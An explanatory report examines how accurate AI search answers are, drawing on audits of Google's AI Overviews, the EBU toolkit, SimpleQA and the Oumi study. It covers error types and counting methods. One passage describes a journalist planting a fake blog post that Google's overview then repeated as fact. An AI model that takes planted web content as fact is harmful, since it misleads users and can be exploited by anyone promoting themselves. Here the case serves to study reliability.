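# How Accurate AI Search Answers Are, and What Launch Demonstrations Show About It

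## How an AI search answer is made and where errors enter

An AI search answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a query, usually using web pages that a search engine retrieves and linking to some of them. It appears above or in place of the ranked list of pages that a conventional search engine gives the user to read. Some of this text is false, and how much depends on the product, the questions and what counts as an error. Published error rates for the same product differ several-fold. Companies have shown false answers even in their launch demonstrations, which raises the question of how much people can learn about daily use from a demonstration.

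Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results, probably have the widest reach. According to PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication, they began as an opt-in experiment in May 2023, launched to US users in May 2024 and expanded to 200 countries by May 2025. Google reported more than two billion users in July 2025, but the feature comes with the search page and users cannot turn it off. AI Mode, a conversational interface on a separate tab of Google Search, passed one billion monthly users in 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's chatbot app, Gemini, passed the same mark in October. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which can search the web before it replies, has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a company figure in *OpenAI*, a notice in the Polish trade publication Press.pl. Microsoft's Copilot and the start-up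 Perplexity offer similar services. These totals overlap, and they include people who use a chatbot for tasks such as drafting emails but never to look up facts.

### From the query to the retrieved pages

Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening the next day. Oumi, an AI start-up, found the error while checking 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's syndicated copy of the Times article, describes the case.

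Google's software first determines whether a query gets an overview at all. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview should appear where it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. It should not appear for highly sensitive topics, and often not for breaking news. Google does not publish the thresholds it uses. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026, and only 13.7% returned an overview. The share was 64.7% among queries phrased as questions and 72.6% among those beginning with "when", like the Marley query.

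The overall rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary searches, because half of those trending queries were about sports and most were short strings of keywords. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the everyday searches of about a thousand American Chrome users early the same year and found overviews on roughly 42% of queries.

The decision to show an answer affects accuracy because sometimes no good page exists, and then the safest output is no answer. Google's own example is the query "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had asked it before May 2024, and hardly any serious page dealt with it, a gap that search specialists call a data void. A satirical article did deal with it, and a geological software company had republished that article on its website. An overview appeared and linked to the company's page. The advice to put glue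 on pizza, from the same weeks, came from a discussion forum. Google says that it has since limited overviews on nonsensical queries and reduced the use of satire. ChatGPT, by contrast, replies to nearly everything, so it has to hold back within the reply, by stating that the answer is not known.

If an overview is to appear, the software next turns the query into several, a step Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may generate further searches for the best herbicides, for removing weeds without chemicals and for preventing weeds. Nikola Todorovic, a Google search engineer, said on a Google podcast that the system retrieves results for these searches in parallel and merges them into one answer, Search Engine Journal reported. A rewritten query can differ from what the user meant. For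 the Marley question, the system might plausibly search for both the year the museum was "founded" and the year the house "became" a museum, and pages may give different dates for the two. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened, because Google does not show the extra queries behind an overview.

The next step is retrieval, in which Google's ranking systems pick pages from its index. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. A reader who scrolls down to check an overview is therefore often looking at different evidence from what the overview cites. The cited domains missing from the first page scored slightly higher on a measure of credibility than those that appeared there.

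The three links under the Marley answer were poor evidence for the year the museum opened. One was a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella, with photographs of a visit but no opening date. Another was a travel blog with inexact information. The third was the museum's Wikipedia page, which gave the founding year as 1986 in one place and 1987 in another. The links did not include the Gleaner's report, which would have confirmed the correct year. This mix of sources is fairly typical, since YouTube, Wikipedia and Facebook were the three most-cited sites in Xu and colleagues' sample.

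Retrieval can also bring in a page that is outdated or that someone has planted. Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview read that there were "no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased", directly above a Daily Mail headline about Hogan's death. Pages from before his death would produce an answer like that, as would a model whose training data ended too early. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, planted a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and put himself at the top of its list of tech journalists. A day later, according to The Star, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the invented contest. A Google spokesperson responded that most such examples are searches people would not actually do. That is a reasonable point about how often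 this happens to ordinary users, but anyone with a product or a reputation to promote can still use the same method.

### From the pages to the finished text

Google's older featured snippets copied a passage word for word from one page. A snippet could be wrong because the page was wrong or because the passage answered a different question, but the copying added no new errors. An AI overview is new text drawn from several pages, and writing that text can add errors.

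A language model produces text in small pieces, and the probability of each piece depends on the model's input and the numerical weights it acquired in training. Retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind most AI search answers, adds material from retrieved pages to the input alongside the query. This makes words that agree with the pages much more probable, but other words remain possible, so the weights, often called the model's "memory", still contribute to every sentence.

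When sources give different years, the model must pick one or report the conflict. The Marley overview gave only the wrong year. Xu and colleagues list a milder case, in which an overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024 although the pages it cited were split between 2023 and 2024. A careful human writer would look for another source or at least mention the discrepancy. The basic procedure requires neither, and much of the training and testing of language models has rewarded guessing over admitting doubt.

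Misreading a page is harder to excuse than failing to find it. In the following three cases, the system had a page with the right information, so better retrieval would not have prevented the error. Asked in what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the organization's site, which listed Ma among 165 inductees, but answered that there was no record of his induction. In an example from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google was asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. It found the right tourism page but named the Neuse instead of the Little River. Xu and colleagues found an overview that described the Artemis II crew as orbiting the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

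An answer can also be partly right and partly wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview on Dick Drago that gave the correct age at death but the wrong date of death. The median overview in Xu and colleagues' sample contained 12 separate claims, so there are many chances for an error to appear alongside correct claims. A grader who checks only the fact the question asked about will miss any errors in the other claims.

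The links in an AI search answer do not always show where its sentences came from. Google's 2025 document explains that AI Mode finds additional supporting pages while it is generating a response, so some links lead to pages the system found after it began writing. A sentence can therefore come from the model's weights and be given a link because the page covers the same subject. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an overview stated that Coachella festival tickets were available on AXS, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. A claim like that is unsupported, though it may still be true. Links can also fail to support correct temperatures in weather answers, because the temperatures come from Google's own data feeds and the figures on the linked forecast page have changed by the time somebody opens it.

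The Marley error is therefore harder to diagnose than it looked. The model may have copied 1987 from the Wikipedia page, where that year appeared, or generated it from its weights, with the three links attached because they concern the museum. The user would see the same screen either way, but the first error calls for better handling of conflicting sources and the second for tying the text more closely to the sources. A correct answer would not have been much easier to check, because the same three links would have supported 1986 no better than 1987.

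### The model, the model with web access, and the product

When people discuss how accurate "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" is, the name can mean three things. The first is the language model by itself, answering from its weights. The second is the same model with a search tool, which software developers can pay to use and many benchmarks test. The third is the product the public uses, which combines a particular version of the model with the company's instructions, a rule for when to answer, a retrieval system, filters and a page design.

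The error rate of a model on its own can't be used as the error rate of a search product built on it. In Google's testing, Gemini 3 produced incorrect information 28% of the time. AI Overviews was using Gemini 3 by February 2026, but Google says the overviews are more accurate than the model alone because they draw on search results first. This is plausible because most of the facts people look up are on some page, and copying from a page is easier than recalling. Users of Google Search can therefore infer little from the 28% figure about how often the overviews are wrong.

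The product also changes. Google's system may write a new overview each time, so two identical queries seconds apart can yield a right answer and a wrong one. Answers can also depend on what the user pays. Rijo reports that free Gemini accounts lost access to all but the lightest model, Flash-Lite, on October 9, 2026, and that consumers get the newer Gemini 4 Argon only with a paid plan. A test of the paid app in November therefore doesn't show what a free user saw that day. The boundaries between products are unclear too. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, describes AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*), while PPC Land notes that the two may run on different models and return different answers and links for the same query.

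### How few readers open the sources

These errors matter more because readers rarely check the sources. The best descriptive evidence is *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026), which analyzed browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked on a source cited in the AI overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with an overview (26% compared with 16%). The study counted clicks only on the first three cited links, so the 1% figure somewhat underestimates clicks on all cited sources. Design may also contribute, since on a phone the sources may stay hidden until the user taps "Show more".

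People who see overviews may be asking the kind of question that needs no click, and the Pew team says its data cannot establish cause. Agarwal and Sen's study can, because it was an experiment. Participants installed a browser extension, which removed the overviews from Google's pages and closed up the gap for a randomly chosen group. On queries that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. That is a drop of 38%, which the researchers later revised to 39.8%. Their later summary says links inside the overviews brought in about 8% of all clicks. This doesn't contradict Pew's 1%, which is a share of visits rather than clicks. Participants who lost the overviews did not rate their searches any worse.

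Readers can sometimes catch an error without opening a link. Punwasi noticed the Hogan mistake from a headline further down the page. But readers would have missed the error in the Marley answer, because nothing about the year 1987 looks odd. Of the three linked pages, only Wikipedia's would have raised a doubt.

### Google's case for expecting few errors

Google first argued publicly that errors should be rare when it was under pressure over the answers about rocks and glue. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post of May 30, 2024, Liz Reid, then head of Search, wrote that the summaries "generally don't 'hallucinate' or make things up" in the way other products built on language models might. Reid's reason was that the model works together with Google's ranking systems, and that Google designed the overviews to include only information supported by "top web results". Reid wrote that errors usually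 occur because the system misinterprets a query, misreads a nuance of language on a page, or has too few good pages to draw on. Reid also said the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but gave no figure for either.

Google repeated the claim in its 2025 document in nearly the same words. It has also always acknowledged that errors occur. Its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to check important information in more than one place.

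If "hallucinate" means inventing something that no page contains, the Marley answer doesn't contradict the claim about hallucination, because 1987 was on Wikipedia. Google could attribute the Yo-Yo Ma answer to misread language. Under this definition, almost any error fits one of Reid's exceptions, so the claim is close to unfalsifiable. The statement about design is easier to test. If overviews show only what top web results back up, the pages linked beside an overview should support each of its claims, and anyone who has the overview and the pages can check whether they do.

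## What counts as a false answer

Checking an AI search answer against its linked pages catches some errors and misses others. In mid-2025 Microsoft's Copilot answered the question "What does NATO do?" and wrote that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The news story it cited, from 2023, backed this up. But Sweden had joined in 2024, and NATO had 32 members. The case comes from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and its toolkit sorts the faults that journalists found in more than 3,000 answers into 38 types. For most questions about accuracy, five broader ones are enough:

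- A false claim does not match the facts, whatever its source says.
- An unsupported claim has no backing in the pages that the answer cites. It may still be true.
- An outdated claim was true once but no longer is when the user reads it.
- A harmful omission leaves out something that would change what a reasonable reader concludes or does.
- A wrong or missing citation gives the reader no page, a page that does not exist, or a page that is not a proper source for the claim.

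### Telling the faults apart

A claim can match its cited source and still be false. Google ranked Thomas Germain as the top hot-dog-eating tech journalist, citing a page that said so, but Germain had made the page up. Claims that the cited sources don't support may still be true, and sometimes nobody can tell. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave precise figures that were in neither of the two pages it cited. SRF's reviewer found it nearly impossible to tell whether the figures were right.

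An omission can mislead even when every sentence is true and well sourced. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, which sounds like one event in nine. According to the cited source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data for a judgment, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

An answer can be sound in every sentence and still be at fault for what it leaves out. No answer can include everything, so an omission should count only if the missing fact matters to the reader. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, an article for the British consumer organization Which?, gives a clear example. Testers asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT gave advice without pointing out the error, and a reader who followed it might have broken the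 tax rules.

An AI answer can make a correct claim but cite a bad source for it. Gemini correctly answered that the Danish and Greenlandic governments had repeatedly said Greenland was not for sale, but the source it linked was another answer by Gemini. Elsewhere it gave web addresses for articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that do not exist. A claim with a wrong link is often unsupported, but the right page may be among the answer's other links. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages that an overview cited, so they did not count a misplaced link against it.

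Outdated claims are harder to separate from false ones, and Copilot's count of NATO members was both. An old fact given with its date, such as that NATO had 30 members at the start of 2023, is outdated without being false, though it doesn't help someone who wants current information. The outdated category is still worth keeping, mainly because comparing an answer with an old page won't catch the error. But old pages aren't always the cause. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although it cited a page that correctly reported his death and Leo XIV's succession. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death.

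### Hard cases

One overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, and Xu and colleagues labeled the claim incorrect. That seems right, because in spaceflight a flyby is not an orbit. But in ordinary speech "orbits" can mean little more than "goes around", so the error is a small one for most people who look up the mission.

Perplexity answered that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. He had held power for about that long, but had spent four of those years as prime minister. The error is serious because the question was how long he had been president. The claim would be false in answer to any question, but how much the error matters depends on what was asked.

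Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is hard to judge because the cited pages gave two release years. A film can open in a few cinemas in December and reach a streaming service in January, which makes either year defensible and "false" too strong a label. At most, the overview can be faulted for not mentioning the disagreement. The Bob Marley Museum, however, opened on one known day, so 1987 is false no matter how many pages repeat it.

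Some claims are true for one reader and false for another. The Sure Start Maternity Grant, a British payment for expectant and new parents, is available in England but not in Scotland. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organization, found that the language model Qwen3-32B falsely told a pregnant woman it was available in Scotland. It's less clear whether to count an answer as false if it recommends the grant without mentioning a country. Chatbots do make this kind of omission. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK.

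A grader can reasonably judge the sentence by what it means to the person who asked. If the user mentioned Glasgow, the claim is false. If the question gave no location, the sentence reads as a rule for the whole UK, which is also false, even though it would not harm most readers. The grader could instead record a harmful omission, since adding a clause about Scotland would correct the answer. Either choice is defensible if the grader applies it to every product and does not count the same mistake twice. Which? found a similar problem when it asked ChatGPT, "Do I need travel insurance?" ChatGPT replied that insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen states, the European countries without border checks between them. The rule covers only people who travel on a visa, and UK residents don't need one.

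Some answers get the question right but something else wrong. The overview on Dick Drago, for example, gave the wrong date of death. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how long Putin had been president, Perplexity added the names of five of his children without giving a source. CBC's reviewer noted that little beyond rumor is public about Putin's family. Whether such an answer counts as false depends on whether the grader checks only the response to the question or every claim in the answer.

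### Claims, answers and queries

A grader can count errors per claim, per answer or per query. If the Drago overview had 12 claims and one was false, its error rate per claim would be 8%. Counted per answer, it would be one answer with an error. A rate per query also includes searches that produced no overview.

The rate per answer is normally higher than the rate per claim, and a simple formula gives an idea of how much higher. Suppose that each claim has the same probability p of being wrong and that errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all n claims in an answer are right is then (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one is wrong is

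1 − (1 − p)^n

In Xu and colleagues' audit, overviews had about 13 claims on average, and a cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims. With p = 0.027 and n = 13, the chance that an overview contains no such claim is 0.973^13, or about 0.70. So about 30% of overviews would contain at least one. This is a rate of contradiction with the sources and not quite a rate of falsehood, since a cited page can itself be wrong. The result also changes a great deal with the faults one includes:

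| Claims that count as faults | Share of claims | Overviews with at least one, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | 30% |
| The same, plus claims on which the cited pages disagree (*Good Grief*) | 4.1% | 42% |
| The same, plus claims that no cited page mentions | 11.0% | 78% |

Errors are not independent. By the broadest definition in the table, 58% of the overviews had at least one fault, well below 78%. Part of the gap is due to length, since overviews ranged up to 64 claims and short ones are more often free of errors. Errors also tend to cluster, so the same number affects fewer answers. The audit found 2,609 contradicted claims in 7,491 overviews. These would affect 35% of the overviews if each were in a different one, but 12% if they always came in threes. The 30% is therefore a rough estimate and probably too high.

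There are several reasons to expect false claims to cluster. One outdated or satirical page can make every claim that the model draws from it wrong. A model can also make further false claims to support its own mistake. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, both long since superseded, on questions where a wrong answer led to a false explanation. GPT-4 identified 87% of the false claims from its own explanations as wrong when it was shown them by themselves.

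Splitting an answer into claims can also create clusters. Xu and colleagues' software divided an overview about the 2026 NFL Draft into 13 claims. Two of them include the opening date, so a single wrong date would produce two false claims. Another three each name one television channel, and each of these counts as much as a claim about the date. A coarser split could give a different error rate for the same text.

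Counting only major errors lowers the figure further. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists found an issue of some kind in 81% of answers to news questions, and a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45%. The effect on the overviews would depend on what share of the contradictions are major. If it were one in four, a share chosen only for illustration, p would fall to just under 0.7% and the estimate would drop from 30% to about 8%.

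Rates per query are lower still for Google, which often shows no overview. If 30% of overviews contained a contradicted claim, people would see such an overview on about 4% of the trending queries in the audit, where overviews were rare. They would see one on nearly 13% of everyday searches, using Agarwal and Sen's figure that 42% of those bring up an overview. ChatGPT seldom declines to reply, so its rates per answer and per query are about the same. Comparing Google and ChatGPT per query would lower Google's rate by including searches for which it wrote nothing. That is fair for measuring how often people meet an AI error, but misleading for judging how far to trust an answer on the screen.

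Counting errors per answer instead of per claim can even reverse a ranking. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems that answer legal questions from retrieved texts, using 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In a system that combined GPT-4 with keyword search, 2.9% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 4.7% in a system that combined the model Mixtral with search by meaning. Yet 30.9% of the GPT-4 system's answers contained at least one such claim, compared with 21.5% of the Mixtral system's. The GPT-4 system wrote longer answers, averaging 13.5 claims to the Mixtral system's 6.0. A lawyer who has to redo every answer that contains an error might prefer the Mixtral system, while one who wants the most correct information per error would prefer the GPT-4 system.

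Das and colleagues also give stricter rates that count only contradicted claims as false. For several systems these are higher than the looser rates, which should be impossible if both are calculated from the same set of claims, so they are hard to interpret.

The formula also helps explain two figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. On prompts where users had reported factual errors, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Suppose each response had 13 claims and the share of false claims fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of one third. The share of responses with at least one false claim would then fall from 81% to 66%, a drop of 18%. OpenAI's actual numbers may be quite different, and a change in the length of responses would also matter. But the two percentages are compatible, and readers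 who saw only one in a headline would get a very different impression of the improvement depending on which one it was.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI separated "open-domain" hallucinations, which are not factual, from "closed-domain" ones, such as a summary that adds information not in the article. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's previous model at avoiding the first kind and 29 points higher at avoiding the second. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) covers both kinds by defining a hallucination as a statement that is "incorrect, invented, or unjustified". The EBU's toolkit has a narrower definition, which places hallucinations among facts that the assistant appears to have made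 up. Under that definition, Copilot's figure of 30 NATO members was not a hallucination, because it came from a news story.

Even studies that define a false answer the same way can use different denominators to calculate the rate, and at least three are in use. Some studies divide by all claims, some by all answers, and others by the questions the system did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

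A developer could publish any of three hallucination rates from the same test results. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 80 correctly, answers 15 wrongly and declines the other 5. Each of its 95 answers has 13 claims, and the only false claims are one in each wrong answer. Of the 1,235 claims, 15 are false, or 1.2%. Of the 95 answers, 15 contain a false claim, or 16%. Of the 20 questions that the system did not answer correctly, it answered 15 wrongly, or 75%.

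Published hallucination rates also depend on whether a study counts answers or claims. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of three AI tools on questions about a set of documents, found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses, or 30%. In Das and colleagues' study, the GPT-4 system had hallucinations in 30.9% of its answers but only 2.9% of its claims. The two studies used different documents and questions, so the similar rates per answer don't show that the tools were equally reliable.

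## Accuracy on questions with known answers

If a question has one agreed answer, a grader can check the product's answer against it without deciding which sources or omissions matter. The best-known accuracy figure for Google's AI Overviews, 91%, comes from a test of this kind. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. Two examples are who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV).

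### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI selected the questions. A paid trainer wrote a question and an answer and linked to a page that supported the answer. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites. Each question also needed a single answer that would not change. A trainer could not ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, because a new season might change the answer, but could ask who her partner was in Season 13.

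The questions also had to be hard. The trainer looked at replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one reply was wrong. This helps rank models, because a test that every model passes can't separate them. But it also means that an error rate on SimpleQA doesn't estimate the error rate on ordinary questions.

To find out how many questions were faulty, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of them. The new answers matched the stored ones 94.4% of the time. Of the 56 mismatches, 15 were right answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, 13 were the trainer's mistakes, and 28 came from problems with the questions. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 3% of the set is faulty. One faulty question asks what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition, but it was there in both 2014 and 2015.

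A model grader compares each reply with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. This is fairly easy for a language model. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies themselves, they disagreed with the grader on two.

### What Google changed

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google later cut the set to 1,000 questions. They allowed only one question per source page, which left 3,095, and then removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664. (The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.) They dropped questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their content, and balanced the topics and types of answer. That left 1,218. They then compared the stored answers with other sources and removed another 145 questions because the sources conflicted or the wording was ambiguous.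 Finally, they removed 73 of the easiest questions.

The new version also grades numbers more leniently. The stored figure for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, and the original grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532. The new grader accepts anything within about 5%.

The 145 discarded questions are 12% of those the team checked, about four times OpenAI's estimate of the fault rate. The way the team chose questions probably explains much of the difference. At each earlier step, the team had preferred questions that leading models got wrong, and good models will seem to get a question wrong if its stored answer is wrong. But the 145 questions alone are 3.4% of the original 4,326, and the team did not check the questions it had dropped earlier. The fault rate of the original set is therefore likely to be somewhat above 3% by Google's standards.

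### Scores with and without web access

In 2024, none of the eight models that OpenAI tested correctly answered half of the SimpleQA questions from memory. The best, o1-preview, got 42.7% right, and GPT-4o got 38.2%. Those scores are out of date. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The Times's figure of 28% incorrect for Gemini 3 appears to come from the remaining 27.9%, which also includes questions that the model declined to answer.

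Newer models can probably answer more factual questions correctly without searching the web. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for difficult factual questions that the company wrote. Without web access, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right, compared with 41% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

Scores from different testers are not always comparable. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group began telling models to guess when unsure in August 2026, and it retired its earlier scores. Epoch AI also suspects that the model Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the questions. This can happen with any public question set, and SimpleQA has been public for two years.

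All these scores measure memory, because the testers turned web search off. Haas and colleagues found "near perfect performance" on SimpleQA Verified when even the models of 2025 could search, and recommend the set only for testing memory. Comparing search systems requires harder questions. In one question from Google's own search test, the system must find three Olympic boxers and then add up their birth years. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores on this test of 83.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 77.7% for GPT-5 and 73.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

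A more recent test put the same questions to the same models with and without search. For Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), the company, which makes software for testing AI systems, used 1,329 questions about events that were 8 to 16 months old:

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% |
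| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% |

The search results in the table came from You.com, a commercial search service that the article presents favorably. The main finding also held with the search tools of OpenAI and Anthropic, with which GPT-5.6 Terra got 81.2% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 78.8%. Search affected accuracy far more than the choice of model did, and a model's score from memory poorly predicted its score with search.

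About a fifth of the answers were still wrong, partly because many of the questions combine several facts. One question was how many service games Carlos Alcaraz lost on the way to the 2022 US Open title plus how many sets he played on the way to the 2025 title. With one set of search results, the model found 24 and 22 and correctly answered 46. With another, it found no support for the 24, counted the 22 twice and answered 44. The models also did worse on questions about disasters and accidents, where casualty figures change as a story develops. They got 75% of these right, compared with 88% of sports questions.

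A model with web access can be nearly perfect on one set of questions and wrong a fifth of the time on another. The type of question explains much of why published error rates differ so widely.

### The New York Times and Oumi study

The models in these tests had a search tool, but the tests did not cover the search page that the public uses. Oumi tested Google's search page for the New York Times. Its software entered the SimpleQA questions one by one in an automated browser. If no AI overview appeared, it tried again after a minute, several times if necessary. It then took a screenshot of the overview, converted the image to text and downloaded the passages that the overview cited. GPT-5 compared the overview with the stored answer, and Oumi's HallOumi++ model judged whether the cited passages supported each claim.

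Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

The news reports said each round had 4,326 searches. But Oumi could assess only 1,609 overviews in the second round, or 37% of the questions, according to the company's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). To assess an overview, Oumi needed every link to lead to a specific passage and had to be able to find each passage on the page. With 1,609 overviews, chance alone would move the result by only about 1.4 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the other 63% of the questions were easier or harder, which can't be determined from the published figures.

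Of the 1,609 overviews, 137 gave the wrong answer. Another 842 (52%) were correct but contained at least one claim that the cited passages did not support. The remaining 630 (39%) were correct and fully supported. Webb calls only these trustworthy, so 61% of the overviews were untrustworthy, not the 50% in the title. The cited passages supported 67% of the 4,876 claims.

"Correct" here means only that the overview got the requested fact right, so the share of overviews with no false claims is probably below 91%.

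The figures for support may be too low. HallOumi++ received only the passage that each link pointed to and the page's title and address, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page could count as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Google's system may also use text outside the linked passages, and even sources that the user never sees.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in finding a high rate of unsupported claims, because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, which detect them. Webb's article advertises the platform and offers new users free credits. HallOumi++ was not publicly available when the article appeared, so outsiders could not repeat the test for unsupported claims. The 91% figure is more trustworthy because they could repeat the test of correctness, which needs only public questions and a model that anyone can pay to use.

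The comparison between the two Gemini versions rests on much less evidence than the headlines suggested. According to Webb's article, it covers only the 158 queries for which Oumi had usable overviews in both rounds. Of those overviews, 37% in October and 56% in February were correct but lacked full support. The Star reported the same percentages as shares of correct answers, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%.

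In this smaller group, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, or by about eight correct answers. A change of that size could easily be chance, especially since Google may answer the same query differently on a second try. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, or by about 22 overviews. That drop is less likely to be chance, so these queries give stronger evidence that support got worse than that accuracy improved.

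The study also found that Facebook ranked second and Reddit fourth among the 5,380 sources the overviews cited. Wrong overviews cited Facebook 7% of the time, and correct ones 5%. If those figures are from the second round, the difference is about three of the 137 wrong overviews, far too few to show that citing Facebook makes errors more likely.

The overviews reached only 91%, which is somewhat surprising because models with search tools score almost perfectly on Google's cleaned set. Faulty questions explain part of the gap. The Decoder suggests another reason is that Google Search was probably running a lighter "Flash" version of Gemini 3. A system that has to answer within moments also has little time to search again if the first results are poor.

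The Decoder also points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. The closest human comparison is OpenAI's third trainer, who matched 94.4% of the stored answers. The overviews did slightly worse. The comparison is rough because the trainer answered a different sample of questions under a different grader, and the set contained only questions on which two other people had already agreed.

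### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson quoted by Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* said that it used "one AI to grade another", that the old benchmark was full of errors, and that the questions did not reflect what people search for.

Google is right that SimpleQA contains errors, but they can explain only part of the overviews' 9% error rate. If 3% of the questions are faulty and the grader marked the overview wrong on all of them, the overviews were right on 91 of every 97 sound questions, which is an error rate of about 6%. If 5% are faulty, the error rate is about 4%. This assumption about grading is the most favorable one for Google, because an overview can also get credit for repeating a stored answer that is wrong.

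Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about three points of each other. Those similar scores don't show that the faults were harmless, because Google's team removed faulty questions, which made the test easier, and then removed easy questions, which made it harder. In Haas and colleagues' figures, the corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, and removing easy questions lowered it to 55.6. Webb also asks whether Oumi should have to test Google's product on a dataset made by Google. But the corrected questions come from the original set, so Oumi could have rescored the overviews it already had and published both results.

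The objection to AI grading is weak when the grader is judging only correctness. Checking whether an overview gives the same year as the answer key takes little judgment, and Google's own team used GPT-4.1 to grade SimpleQA Verified. OpenAI's grader did wrongly reject 15 of the third trainer's 1,000 answers, so similar errors might explain one or two of the nine percentage points.

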